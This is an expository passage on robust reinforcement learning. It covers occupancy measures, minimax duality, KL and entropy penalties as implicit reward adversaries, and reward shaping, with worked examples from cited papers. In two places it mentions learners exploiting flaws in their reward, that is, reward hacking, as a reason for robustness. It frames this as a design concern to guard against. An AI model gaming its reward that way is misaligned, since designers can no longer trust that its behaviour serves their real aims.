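# Robust reinforcement learning against uncertain rewards and environment dynamics

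## Policies, occupancy measures and games against an adversary

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial and error. The learner acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Most of the theory assumes that the rewards measure what the designer cares about and that the real environment responds the way the practice one does. Robust reinforcement learning drops one or both assumptions. It models the error as an opponent who picks the reward, or the environment's responses, from a set of candidates, always choosing what is worst for the learner. The aim is to find the behaviour that does best against that opponent.

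The earliest paper on robust Markov decision processes dates from 1973, according to Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), but the field became active only in the mid-2000s. As motivation, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, mention a driving policy that learns in a simulator and then meets real weather and traffic, and a reward model that engineers fit to a limited set of human labels. Against many kinds of adversary, the worst-case return equals the ordinary return minus a simple penalty. This result recurs throughout the subject, but working out when it holds takes some mathematical tools.

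### Markov decision processes and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), a distribution p₀ over starting states, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step the learner sees the state s, takes an action a and receives r(s, a). The environment then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The sets of states and actions are finite in what follows.

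A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. (A policy may also look at the whole history; one that looks only at the current state is *stationary*.) Policy and dynamics together fix the probability of every trajectory:

Pr(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = p₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

The expected return is the average, over these trajectories, of the discounted sum of rewards:

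R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

The return is not concave in the policy π, so the usual tools for concave maximisation do not apply directly. Grand-Clément gives a small example that amounts to a building with two rooms. From the entrance, action a₁ leads to the left room and a₂ to the right room. In the left room a₁ leads to a prize, in the right room a₂ does, and the wrong action leads to a dead end. A learner that always plays a₁ reaches the prize, as does one that always plays a₂. The average of these two policies gives each action probability ½ everywhere, and it does worse than either because the learner ends up in the dead end half the time.

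A change of variable repairs this. The occupancy measure of a policy is its discounted count of visits to each state-action pair:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Its entries sum to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ turns the counts into shares of time that sum to 1, which is the version that Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, use; the return then becomes an average reward per step, and nothing else changes. Swapping the order of the sums in the definition of return gives

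R(π) = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) r(s, a) = ⟨μ, r⟩

which is linear in μ when r stays fixed, and linear in r when μ stays fixed. Almost everything about uncertain rewards follows from that one line.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The time a learner spends in a state has to come from somewhere: either it started there or it arrived from another pair. So for every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s, a) μ(s, a), with μ ≥ 0

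These flow constraints are linear, so the set M of feasible occupancy measures is a convex polytope, and any mixture of two members is also in M. Each μ in M is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy π(a|s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b), which can choose actions arbitrarily in states the learner never visits. For fixed dynamics, history-dependent policies produce only occupancy measures in M, so a stationary policy can match any occupancy measure they produce.

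In the two-room building, we can average the occupancy measures of the two winning policies instead of the policies themselves. All the mass in the left room is then on a₁, and all the mass in the right room is on a₂. The resulting policy chooses each room with equal probability at the entrance and takes the correct action in that room, so it always wins.

Planning in a known MDP is therefore the linear programme of maximising ⟨μ, r⟩ over M. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners of M correspond to deterministic policies, so an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Robust problems often have no optimal policy that is deterministic.

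### The worst case and the average case

The robust problem is

max over π of min over (r, P) in U of R(π; r, P)

where U is the uncertainty set. The inner minimum is the worst-case value of π. The rule is older than reinforcement learning. Between 1939 and 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald developed the principle of ranking decisions by their worst outcomes and taking the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Wald's model is a game in which the decision-maker moves first and the second player replies with full knowledge of the decision. Here too the learner commits to a policy and the adversary answers it.

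The adversary usually represents ignorance about the environment rather than a real opponent, and the justification for it is statistical. Suppose we build U from data so that it contains the true environment with probability 95%. Whenever it does, a policy's minimum value over U is a lower bound on its value in the true environment. The robust policy therefore achieves at least its worst-case value with probability at least 95%.

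A designer could instead maximise the average return over many environments. An example from Grand-Clément shows how this differs from maximising the worst case. There is one state and two actions. The rewards for (a₁, a₂) are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the policy plays a₁ with probability x. Suppose the first pair has a 60% chance of being correct. The average reward per step is 0.6x + 0.4(1−x), which is largest at x = 1. The policy then always plays a₁ and averages 0.6, but it earns nothing if the second pair is correct. The worst-case reward is min(x, 1−x), which is largest at x = ½ and guarantees an average of 0.5 under either pair.

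In this example, the guarantee lowers the average return by a tenth of a point. Averaging needs a probability for every environment, which the designer may not have. The maximin rule needs only a list of environments, but one unrealistic environment on the list can determine the whole policy. If only the rewards vary, averaging gives an ordinary MDP with a deterministic solution, because the average of ⟨μ, r⟩ is ⟨μ, average r⟩. If the dynamics also vary, the averaged problem, sometimes called "soft-robust", is itself computationally hard.

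### When the order of play does not matter

If the adversary had to commit first, the learner would do at least as well, because it could respond to the adversary's choice. Max-min therefore never exceeds min-max in any game. In the two-action example, the learner earns 1 per step if it sees which reward pair is in force, but can guarantee only ½ if it moves first.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the gap is zero when each player chooses a probability distribution over finitely many options and the payoff is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's choice separately. Maurice Sion's 1958 version has weaker conditions. For a continuous payoff, the gap is zero if both players choose from convex, compact sets (here, compact means closed and bounded) and the payoff is quasi-concave in the maximiser's choice and quasi-convex in the minimiser's. A function is quasi-convex if its largest value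 on any line segment is at an endpoint.

Uncertain rewards meet these conditions with room to spare. M is convex and compact, and ⟨μ, r⟩ is bilinear. So for any fixed convex compact set 𝓡 of reward functions,

max over μ in M of min over r in 𝓡 of ⟨μ, r⟩ = min over r in 𝓡 of max over μ in M of ⟨μ, r⟩

Both Grand-Clément and Gadot and colleagues prove this strong duality, and neither needs the errors in different states to be independent of one another.

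The gap arose because the set containing only (1, 0) and (0, 1) is not convex. If the adversary can choose any point (t, 1−t) on the segment between them, with t from 0 to 1, then an adversary moving first picks t = ½, the learner can earn at most ½, and the gap closes. Adding the segment does not reduce what the learner can guarantee when moving first, because a linear function on a segment takes its minimum at one of the ends.

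With the two-element set, a learner who sees its rewards could try one action, work out which pair is in force, and earn 1 per step from then on. Grand-Clément rules this out by excluding past rewards from the history on which a policy may depend. The filled-in set needs no such rule, because the adversary can choose (½, ½), and then seeing the rewards doesn't help the learner.

The two optimal choices form a saddle point (μ\*, r\*), and μ\* is an optimal solution of the ordinary MDP with reward r\*. Running standard reinforcement learning on the worst reward r\* can still produce a policy that is not robust, because other policies may also be optimal for r\*. In the example, r\* is (½, ½) and every policy is optimal for it, including "always a₁", which has a worst case of 0. One therefore has to solve for μ\* itself. For a finite list of K reward functions, this is again a linear programme,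 which maximises a number t subject to the flow constraints and to t ≤ ⟨μ, rᵢ⟩ for each i. It adds one variable and K constraints to ordinary planning.

The learner's best policy can now depend on the starting state, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a single policy that is optimal from every start. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states whose rewards share one unknown parameter. The adversary gains from a high value of the parameter in one state and from a low value in the other. If the learner always starts in the second state, it should always play a₁ there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should play a₁ in the second state only half the time, because the adversary can no longer choose a value that suits both states.

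### Why dynamics are harder

The argument fails if the adversary picks P instead of r. The minimax theorem requires that each player's set of options does not depend on the other's move, but the flow constraints contain P, so the set M changes with the adversary's choice. The learner can commit only to a policy, which determines the occupancy measure together with the dynamics.

Going back to π as the learner's variable does not rescue the theorem, because the return is not convex in P. Take a learner in another of Grand-Clément's examples who always plays the same action. From the start it moves with probability p to a second state, and otherwise to a state that pays ½ per step forever. From the second state it moves with probability p′ to a state that pays −1 forever, and otherwise to one that pays +1 forever. Up to a constant factor its return is

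pγ(1 − 2p′) + (1 − p)/2

which contains the product of p and p′. Let γ = 0.9 and move the two probabilities together, p = p′ = t. The value is 0.5 at t = 0 and −0.9 at t = 1, but 0.522 at t = 0.1, which is above both endpoints. So even quasi-convexity fails, after only two uncertain transitions in a row. Longer chains multiply more probabilities together.

For a general convex set of transition kernels, even computing the worst-case value of one given policy is NP-hard, because the adversary's problem can encode the search for a route that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once. Strong duality holds again, by a different proof, when the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately in each state.

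Uncertainty about both r and P creates another problem when rewards depend on the next state. The expected reward of an action is then Σ P(s′|s, a) r(s, a, s′), which multiplies two unknowns, so a convex set of (r, P) pairs can produce a non-convex set of expected rewards. Most papers avoid this by writing the reward as r(s, a), but Grand-Clément points out that this loses generality when both r and P are uncertain.

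### Convex conjugates and divergences

The convex conjugate is what connects a penalty to a game. For a function Ω it is

Ω\*(y) = max over x of ⟨x, y⟩ − Ω(x)

One can read x as a production plan, y as a list of prices and Ω(x) as the cost of the plan; Ω\*(y) is then the best profit at those prices. The conjugate of ½x² is ½y², for instance. If Ω is convex (and satisfies a mild continuity condition), taking the conjugate twice gives Ω back, so that Ω(μ) = max over y of ⟨μ, y⟩ − Ω\*(y). Subtract this from the return:

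⟨μ, r⟩ − Ω(μ) = min over y of [ ⟨μ, r − y⟩ + Ω\*(y) ]

The left side describes a learner with a penalty and no opponent. The right side adds an opponent who lowers the reward by y and incurs a penalty of Ω\*(y). The two sides are equal for every μ, so any convex penalty on the occupancy measure is equivalent to a game over rewards, which we can identify by computing the penalty's conjugate.

The penalties that matter most here are divergences, which measure how far one distribution x lies from another, p. Nachum and Dai define the family of f-divergences by averaging a convex function f of the ratio x/p under p. Taking f(u) = u log u gives the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the expected log-ratio under x. Taking f(u) = (u−1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, the variance of the ratio under p. For a fair coin p = (0.5, 0.5) and a loaded one x = (0.9, 0.1), with natural logarithms:

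KL(x‖p) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37

χ²(x‖p) = 0.5 (1.8 − 1)² + 0.5 (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

Neither is a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the coins changes the values, to about 0.51 for KL and 1.78 for the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence grows far more because one of the ratios is now 5, and it squares large ratios while KL takes their logarithm. Both are infinite if x gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p.

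The conjugate examples also use the fair coin as p, with y = (1, 0), which assigns 1 to heads and 0 to tails. The conjugate of KL over probability distributions is the log of the average exponential, log E_p[exp y]. Here that is log((e + 1)/2) ≈ 0.62, and the maximising x is about (0.73, 0.27). The conjugate of chi-squared over distributions is the mean of y plus a quarter of its variance, as long as this doesn't require a negative probability. Here that is 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625, and the maximising x is (0.625, 0.375).

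Nachum and Dai point out that the restriction to distributions matters. If x may be any function, the chi-squared conjugate in this example is 0.625, and its maximiser is not a distribution, because its entries sum to 1.25.

Multiplying the penalty Ω by a weight κ changes its conjugate from Ω\*(y) to κΩ\*(y/κ). For KL this is κ log E_p[exp(y/κ)], which is close to the average of y under p when κ is large and approaches the maximum of y as κ approaches zero.

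### Hard sets, costs, and sets that depend on the policy

An uncertainty set with a hard boundary is a special kind of cost. The adversary pays nothing for a move inside the set and an infinite amount for a move outside. The conjugate of that zero-or-infinity function is the largest value of ⟨x, y⟩ over x in the set, and for simple shapes it has a closed form. Gadot and colleagues let the adversary choose any reward within distance ε of a nominal r₀, where an Lₚ norm over all state-action pairs measures the distance. The worst-case return is then

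⟨μ, r₀⟩ − ε‖μ‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

A hard set can therefore also reduce to a penalty, which here grows as the policy concentrates its visits. With one state, two actions, r₀ = (0.6, 0.4), Euclidean distance and ε = 0.5, always playing the better action guarantees a reward of 0.1 per step, while playing it about 65% of the time guarantees 0.16.

With a finite cost, the guarantee covers every change y to the reward but weakens as the cost Ω\*(y) rises. Let V be the penalised return ⟨μ, r⟩ − Ω(μ). By the identity above, the policy earns at least V − Ω\*(y) when the true reward is r − y. A hard set guarantees the same minimum return for every y inside it and, by itself, nothing for y outside it.

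Lagrange multipliers link the two descriptions. For a fixed policy and a convex cost, limiting the adversary's cost to ε has, under mild conditions, the same effect as penalizing that cost at some rate κ, but the right κ depends on the policy. Training with a fixed κ in effect uses a different radius ε for each policy along the way, so a guarantee for a fixed κ does not automatically carry over to a set of fixed radius.

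The uncertainty set itself might also depend on the policy. This is easy to confuse with a fixed set whose *worst member* depends on the policy. In the norm ball of Gadot and colleagues with p = 2, for example, the worst reward function lowers the reward of each pair by ε μ(s, a)/‖μ‖₂, so the reduction is largest for the pairs the learner visits most often. The set stays fixed, and the minimax theorem applies. If the set 𝓡(π) changes with the policy, the adversary cannot move first, because its options are undefined until the learner has chosen a policy.

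Adding an entropy bonus makes the reward depend on the policy. Nachum and Dai give the example r(s, a) − log π(a|s), under which the optimal policy may have to randomise. If the set of rewards can also depend on the policy, then a method that subtracts any penalty g(π) is robust to some set. To see this, let 𝓡(π) contain the single reward function r − (1−γ)g(π). Since the entries of μ sum to 1/(1−γ), the worst case over this set is exactly R(π) − g(π). A policy-dependent set can still describe real uncertainty, for example when a learner gathers data as it goes and so knows more about the places it visits. But this construction doesn't show that the errors in the set could really occur, so that needs a separate argument.

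## KL-penalised policies as a defence against changed rewards

Many reinforcement learning methods penalise the learner for moving away from a reference policy π0. The penalty is usually κ times the KL divergence of the learner's policy from π0, which may be uniform, an earlier version of the policy, or (for language models) the model before this stage of training. Designers mostly add it to keep training stable or to keep the learner exploring, but it also puts the learner in a game against an adversary who changes the rewards. The last section ended with a construction that makes any penalty "robust" to a set of rewards built around the policy. The KL penalty improves on this because its set is the same for every policy.

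### Deriving the adversary

Start with a single decision. The learner plays action a with probability π(a), receives r(a), and maximises

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − κ KL(π‖π0)

In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) studied this objective, known as the free energy, as a model of an agent that lacks the resources to examine every option. In this model, π0 is what the agent would do without deliberating, and the KL term is the penalty for deliberating. They showed that the same formula describes a game.

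Take any list of changes Δr(a) and consider the expression

Σₐ π(a) Δr(a) − κ [ Σₐ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/κ) − 1 ]

It is concave in Δr, so its maximum is where the derivative is zero. That happens when π(a) = π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/κ), or equivalently

Δr(a) = κ log( π(a)/π0(a) )

At this point the bracket vanishes, because π sums to 1, and what remains is exactly κ KL(π‖π0). So the penalty equals the maximum of the expression over Δr. Subtracting it from the expected reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

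Σₐ π(a) r(a) − κ KL(π‖π0) = min over Δr of { Σₐ π(a) [r(a) − Δr(a)] + κ [ Σₐ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/κ) − 1 ] }

On the right-hand side, an adversary subtracts Δr from the reward and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with Δr. A negative Δr raises the reward and lowers the penalty. Ortega and Lee scale the penalty slightly differently, so their worst-case reductions differ from these by the constant κ log κ, which does not change the best policy.

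The bracket differs from the log version of the KL conjugate in the last section because the maximisation here isn't restricted to probability distributions. Both versions give the same penalty for any policy that sums to 1, but this one gives the adversary a single worst change. With the log version, the adversary could lower every action's reward by an extra constant and the conjugate would rise by exactly that constant, so there would be infinitely many worst changes.

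For a sequence of decisions, apply the identity in each state and weight it by μ(s) = Σₐ μ(s, a), the discounted time spent there:

⟨μ, r⟩ − κ Σₛ μ(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)) = min over Δr of { ⟨μ, r − Δr⟩ + κ Σₛ μ(s) [ Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(Δr(s, a)/κ) − 1 ] }

### The rewards a policy is protected against

The price in this game depends on μ(s), so it still varies with the policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that a hard limit can replace it. The adversary may make any change that satisfies, in every state,

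Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(Δr(s, a)/κ) ≤ 1

and pays nothing for it. The worst change is still Δr = κ log(π/π0). It lies on the boundary of the set, since putting it into the left side gives Σₐ π(a|s) = 1. For every changed reward r′ = r − Δr in the set,

⟨μ, r′⟩ ≥ ⟨μ, r⟩ − κ Σₛ μ(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s))

The proof starts from the definition of the conjugate, which implies that Σₐ π Δr − κ KL(π‖π0) is at most κ log Σₐ π0 exp(Δr/κ) for any π. Inside the set, this logarithm is at most zero, so the change lowers the policy's expected reward in each state by at most κ KL(π‖π0). Weighting these bounds by μ(s) and summing over states gives the guarantee, which holds for every policy, including badly trained ones.

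Brekelmans and colleagues write the set with a subscript π, but the condition contains only π0 and κ. It is a fixed convex set, and the order of play makes no difference to the value of the game. (The set is unbounded, because bonuses can be as large as the adversary likes, but Sion's theorem needs only one player to have a compact set of choices, and the learner's set M is compact.)

Under this condition, the adversary can lower the reward of one action only by raising the reward of another in the same state, and the cut to action a's reward always stays below κ log(1/π0(a)). With two actions and a uniform π0, this bound is 0.69κ. Because the exponential is convex, the average of Δr under π0 can't be positive, so no reward function in the set lowers the average reward of the reference policy in any state.

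### Why the best policy is indifferent

In the one-step problem the best policy is

π\*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/κ) / Z, where Z = Σₐ π0(a) exp(r(a)/κ)

For the optimal policy π\*, the worst-case change to the reward is κ log(π\*/π0) = r(a) − κ log Z. After the adversary subtracts this, every action has the same reward, κ log Z, so the learner is indifferent between them. Ortega and Lee point out that such indifference is typical of a Nash equilibrium, game theory's term for a saddle point or its equivalent with more players. If one action still had a higher reward than the rest, the learner would shift probability towards it, and the adversary would then gain by cutting that reward further. An action that the learner never played would also be unstable. The adversary could reduce its own penalty by adding a bonus to that action, and would lose nothing because the learner never collects the bonus.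 It would therefore keep raising the bonus until the action became worthwhile for the learner to play.

With many steps, the long-run value of an action takes the place of its reward. Let V(s) be the best penalised return from state s, and let

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Then V(s) = κ log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/κ), and the worst-case change for the best policy is

Δr(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

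This difference is known in reinforcement learning as the advantage, and it measures how much better an action is than the state's overall value. The adversary subtracts each action's advantage from its reward, which lowers the reward for good actions and raises it for bad ones. Brekelmans and colleagues note that the equality fails for suboptimal policies, so it can also be used to test whether training has converged. Path consistency learning algorithms use the squared violation of this equality as their training loss.

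Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, reached the same adversary from another direction. They prove the last section's equivalence between convex penalties and games over rewards for any objective that is concave in the occupancy measure. If the adversary's price never falls when it deepens a cut, the worst reward r′ has the form

r′(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

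They also prove that the learned policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case reward, and call this "particularly striking". But as in the last section, other policies can also be optimal for that reward. When the reward has the form above, every policy is optimal because the discounted sum of rewards telescopes. Each −γV(s′) cancels the next step's V(s), leaving only the starting state's value.

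Husain and colleagues also have a result about Q-learning, which estimates Q by regression towards the target r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) and never fits that target perfectly. They show that the best penalised return also equals the minimum, over all estimates Q, of the estimated value at the start plus κΩ\*(error/κ), where the error is the target minus the estimate. The regression error takes the place of Δr, so tolerating some of this error is mathematically the same as tolerating a change in the reward.

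### Two actions, worked through

Brekelmans and colleagues use an example with one state, rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and a uniform π0. At κ = 1 the best policy is about (0.574, 0.426). The worst-case reductions in reward are 0.139 for the first action and −0.161 for the second, so both rewards become 0.961. The condition holds with equality, since ½(e^0.139 + e^−0.161) = 1.

At κ = 0.1 the policy is (0.953, 0.047), the changes are +0.064 and −0.236, and both actions end up with a reward of 1.036. The guaranteed reward is higher than before, but it holds for a much smaller set of rewards. The table shows what each of four policies earns under the original rewards and the least it can earn in each set.

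| Policy | Original rewards | Worst case in the κ = 0.1 set | Worst case in the κ = 1 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1.100 | 1.031 | 0.407 |
| Best for κ = 0.1 | 1.086 | 1.036 | 0.583 |
| Best for κ = 1 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.961 |
| Uniform (π0) | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Against the larger set, randomising more than doubles the reward the learner can guarantee, but it lowers the learner's reward by 0.128 if the original rewards are right. Against the smaller set, randomising guarantees only 0.005 more than always playing the first action. The deterministic policy does so badly in the last column because the adversary can cut the first action's reward by almost 0.69 if it also gives the second action an enormous bonus, which the learner never collects.

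We can also find the policy by plotting the set, with the changed reward of the first action on the horizontal axis and that of the second on the vertical. The two actions have equal changed rewards on the diagonal, which meets the edge of the set at the worst-case reward. The slope of the edge at that point is −π(a₁)/π(a₂). With a very strong penalty, the edge is almost straight. With a very weak one, the set is close to a rectangle and the policy is nearly deterministic.

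### Alpha-divergences

Brekelmans and colleagues extend the analysis to alpha-divergences, a family of penalties indexed by a number α:

D_α = [ 1 − Σₐ π0(a)^(1−α) π(a)^α ] / [ α(1 − α) ]

The α-divergence becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals half the chi-squared divergence at α = 2. With this penalty, the worst-case reward change has a power of π/π0 in place of the logarithm, plus a term that is the same for every action in a state.

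The main practical difference is that the best policy can drop an action completely. The KL penalty becomes infinitely steep as an action's probability approaches zero, so every action that π0 allows keeps some probability. At α = 2 the slope stays finite. In the same example, with α = 2 and κ = 0.1, the learner always plays the first action. The reward changes are +0.05 and −0.15, which leaves the two actions with rewards of 1.05 and 0.95. The learner is now indifferent only among the actions it plays, and an unused action can stay worse. The shape of the set also changes. At κ = 0.1, its boundary is wider than the KL boundary for α = −1 and tighter for α = 3.

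One can also penalise the whole occupancy measure μ for departing from a reference μ0. With KL, the worst-case change to the reward is κ log(μ/μ0), and the adversary can offset a lower reward in one state with a higher reward in another. For other values of α, the argument for the robust set no longer holds, and the original reward may not belong to the set.

### The grid-world demonstration

Brekelmans and colleagues used a small grid world as their multi-step problem. The learner gets +5 for picking up a pill, −1 for stepping into water and nothing elsewhere, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. They trained policies at three penalty strengths with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action. They then coloured each action by the worst-case change in its reward.

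In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary cuts the reward for moving right and adds bonuses for moving up or down, towards the water. The strongest KL penalty protects against the largest cuts but gives the lowest penalised return. With the weakest penalty, the policy is nearly deterministic and the adversary can change the rewards only slightly. In every state, the action value Q minus the adversary's reward change Δr was equal across the actions, which confirms that the policies had converged.

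The demonstration shows what the implied adversary looks like. It doesn't compare penalised and unpenalised policies under altered rewards, so it is not evidence that the penalty helps against the mistakes designers really make.

### What the equivalence proves

The mathematics is exact, but the KL penalty determines which reward changes the policy is robust to. This set of changes is not based on a study of how reward functions go wrong, and it excludes some of the most common errors.

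Suppose the first action in the example is really worth 1.0 and the designer correctly values the second at 0.8. Then Δr = (0.1, 0), and the average of exp(Δr/κ) under π0 is above 1 for every κ, so no penalty strength brings this error into the set. The same is true whenever the designer overrates some actions and underrates none, which is a natural worry when a learner exploits flaws in its reward. Raising κ enlarges the set, but even in the limit it contains only reward changes that do not lower π0's average reward in any state.

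The policy keeps some protection against reward errors outside the set, because the version of the game with a penalty on reward changes still applies. With the log form of the penalty and κ = 1, the error lowers the guarantee by log ½(e^0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.051, so the policy is guaranteed at least 0.961 − 0.051 = 0.910. It actually earns 0.915, whereas always playing the first action would earn 1.0. Randomising does better only if the error changes which action is better, and whether that is likely depends on the application.

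The same penalty can correspond to more than one set of rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues compare their set with one from a 2021 paper by Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor, who start from a chosen set and derive the penalty. For KL, the two sets share the same worst-case reward and so lead to the same objective, but the 2021 set is smaller and has a different shape. A designer who wants to claim robustness to a particular error therefore has to check that error against the set's condition, not just that training included a KL term. With a uniform π0, the KL and Shannon entropy penalties differ only by a constant, but that constant changes which rewards are in the set and has caused a dispute over what entropy protects against.

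The condition also treats each state separately, so the adversary can choose the worst allowed reward in every state at once. Real errors often have a common cause, and an uncertainty set that links the states can be less pessimistic. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers true rewards that are correlated with the designer's proxy, and reports that the equivalence no longer applies there, so the max-min problem has to be solved or approximated directly. The norm ball in the last section links all the states and still reduces to a penalty, but that penalty depends on the whole occupancy measure, so the state-by-state KL term can't reproduce it.

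### Rewards that rank policies the same way

A robust set can also contain many reward functions that rank policies identically. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The discounted additions telescope to −Φ(s₀), so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The worst-case reward above is an example, because it equals a zero reward shaped with Φ = −V, averaged over the next state.

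In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) argue that such duplicates waste the adversary's effort. With exact gradients, the adversary would have no reason to move between equivalent rewards, but with noisy estimates it drifts among them. They therefore keep only one reward from each family of equivalent rewards. They prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged, provided the shift is zero, which they ensure by setting Φ to zero at the start.

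Their own illustration shows why the proviso matters. Two actions lead to the same next state, and each action's reward can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change which action is better, so they subtract the second reward from both, which makes the second reward zero. Before this change, the worst pair of rewards is (0, 0), and every policy has a worst case of 0. Afterwards, always playing the first action has a worst case of −1, while always playing the second still has 0. The change preserves the ranking under each reward but alters the robust problem, unless the reward in the next state makes up for the shift.

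For KL and entropy penalties, Liu and colleagues show that the equivalence between penalty and adversary also holds exactly for the reduced set, so their algorithm needs no explicit adversary. A neural network learns a potential that minimises the shaped reward, as measured by the conjugate Ω\*. PPO, a policy-gradient method, then trains on the shaped reward with the usual penalty. They prove convergence only when the projection loss is strongly convex, and acknowledge that neural networks don't satisfy this condition.

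The explicit game was tested in a small grid world with a Euclidean norm ball. A substantial share of the ordinary adversary's updates went in directions that only reshaped the reward. Removing those directions brought the share close to zero and clearly raised the worst-case return.

The larger comparison covered eight tasks: five simulated robots, two Atari games and a robotic hand that manipulates a pen. Liu and colleagues used five random seeds and measured returns under the original reward. With the KL penalty, shaping raised the average return from 1,583 to 3,288 on HalfCheetah, from 2,677 to 3,577 on Walker2d and from 4,434 to 6,087 on the pen task. The gain on Humanoid was smaller, from 373 to 418. The Pong score rose from 15.2 to 17.9, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. With the entropy penalty, the gains ranged from 9% to 38%.

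Shaping probably produces these gains by making the problem easier to learn with limited training. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues report faster convergence. Shaping shifts every policy's return equally, so it doesn't change which policy maximises the penalised return and can't strengthen the guarantee. Both sides of each comparison used a penalty, so the results don't show how much the penalty itself helps.

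Another set of tests changed the rewards. For four of the robots, training included random shifts that could reward moving backwards, and the evaluation used the original reward. For the fifth, a reaching arm, the researchers moved the target at test time. Under the entropy penalty, the shaped versions generally lost less performance as the changes grew.

On Walker2d, Liu and colleagues also restored the removed shaping term a quarter at a time, under the largest reward shift. The return fell steadily from −188 with none of the term to −260 with all of it. A random potential scored −226, with a wide margin of error, and a plain Euclidean projection scored −199. So removing the redundant shaping term helps, and most of the benefit doesn't depend on matching the projection to the penalty. But neither version learned to walk forwards at this level of error, whereas the same robot earned about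 3,400 with shaping when the training rewards were correct.

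## What maximum entropy reinforcement learning is robust to

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL, rewards the learner for acting randomly. Its objective adds κ times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

J(π; P, r) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + κ H(π(·|sₜ)) ], with H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The entropy is zero if the policy always plays the same action, and log|A| if it plays all |A| actions equally often. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for controlling simulated robots, maximises this objective. The entropy bonus differs from the KL penalty with a uniform π0 only by the constant κ log|A| per step, but researchers disagree over which rewards the bonus protects against. A separate claim is that it protects against changed dynamics.

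Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, asked what problem a random policy could solve, since an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. They found the usual explanations unconvincing. For instance, researchers often say that entropy improves exploration, but many of them then test a deterministic version of the policy they trained.

One of their answers is the search for an unknown goal. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and the learner repeats the same policy until it finds the cookie. The expected number of tries is 0.8/π(left) + 0.2/π(right). A learner that always looks in the left jar may search forever. The best policy chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability, so it looks left two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 tries on average.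 MaxEnt RL with κ = 1 and a reward of ½ log p finds this policy. The example depends on the learner being unable to remember where it has looked, since with memory it would need at most two tries.

Their other answer is a game against an adversary who changes the rewards.

### Changed rewards

In the 2019 version of this game, the adversary picks any policy q and replaces the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − κ log q(a|s)

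The average of −log q under π is smallest when q = π, and it then equals the entropy of π. So the worst-case return is exactly J(π; P, r). As a check, Eysenbach and Levine ran MaxEnt RL on ten random single-state bandit problems, each with five actions. It converged to the policy with the best worst-case return. Fictitious play, a standard algorithm for zero-sum games, did so only when it was also given the rewards of actions it hadn't taken.

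The theorem became better known in a later form, from Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. There the adversary has a budget ε for a whole episode of T undiscounted steps, and may choose any r′ that satisfies

E[ Σₜ κ log Σₐ exp((r(sₜ, a) − r′(sₜ, a))/κ) ] ≤ ε

The expectation is over the states that π visits, so the set depends on the policy, and the adversary can use most of its budget in a few states. The theorem is that the worst-case return equals J for some ε > 0.

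With discrete actions this can't be right. Write Δr for r − r′. For any change to the rewards, the conjugate inequality gives

Σₐ π(a|s) Δr(s, a) ≤ κ log Σₐ exp(Δr(s, a)/κ) − κ H(π(·|s))

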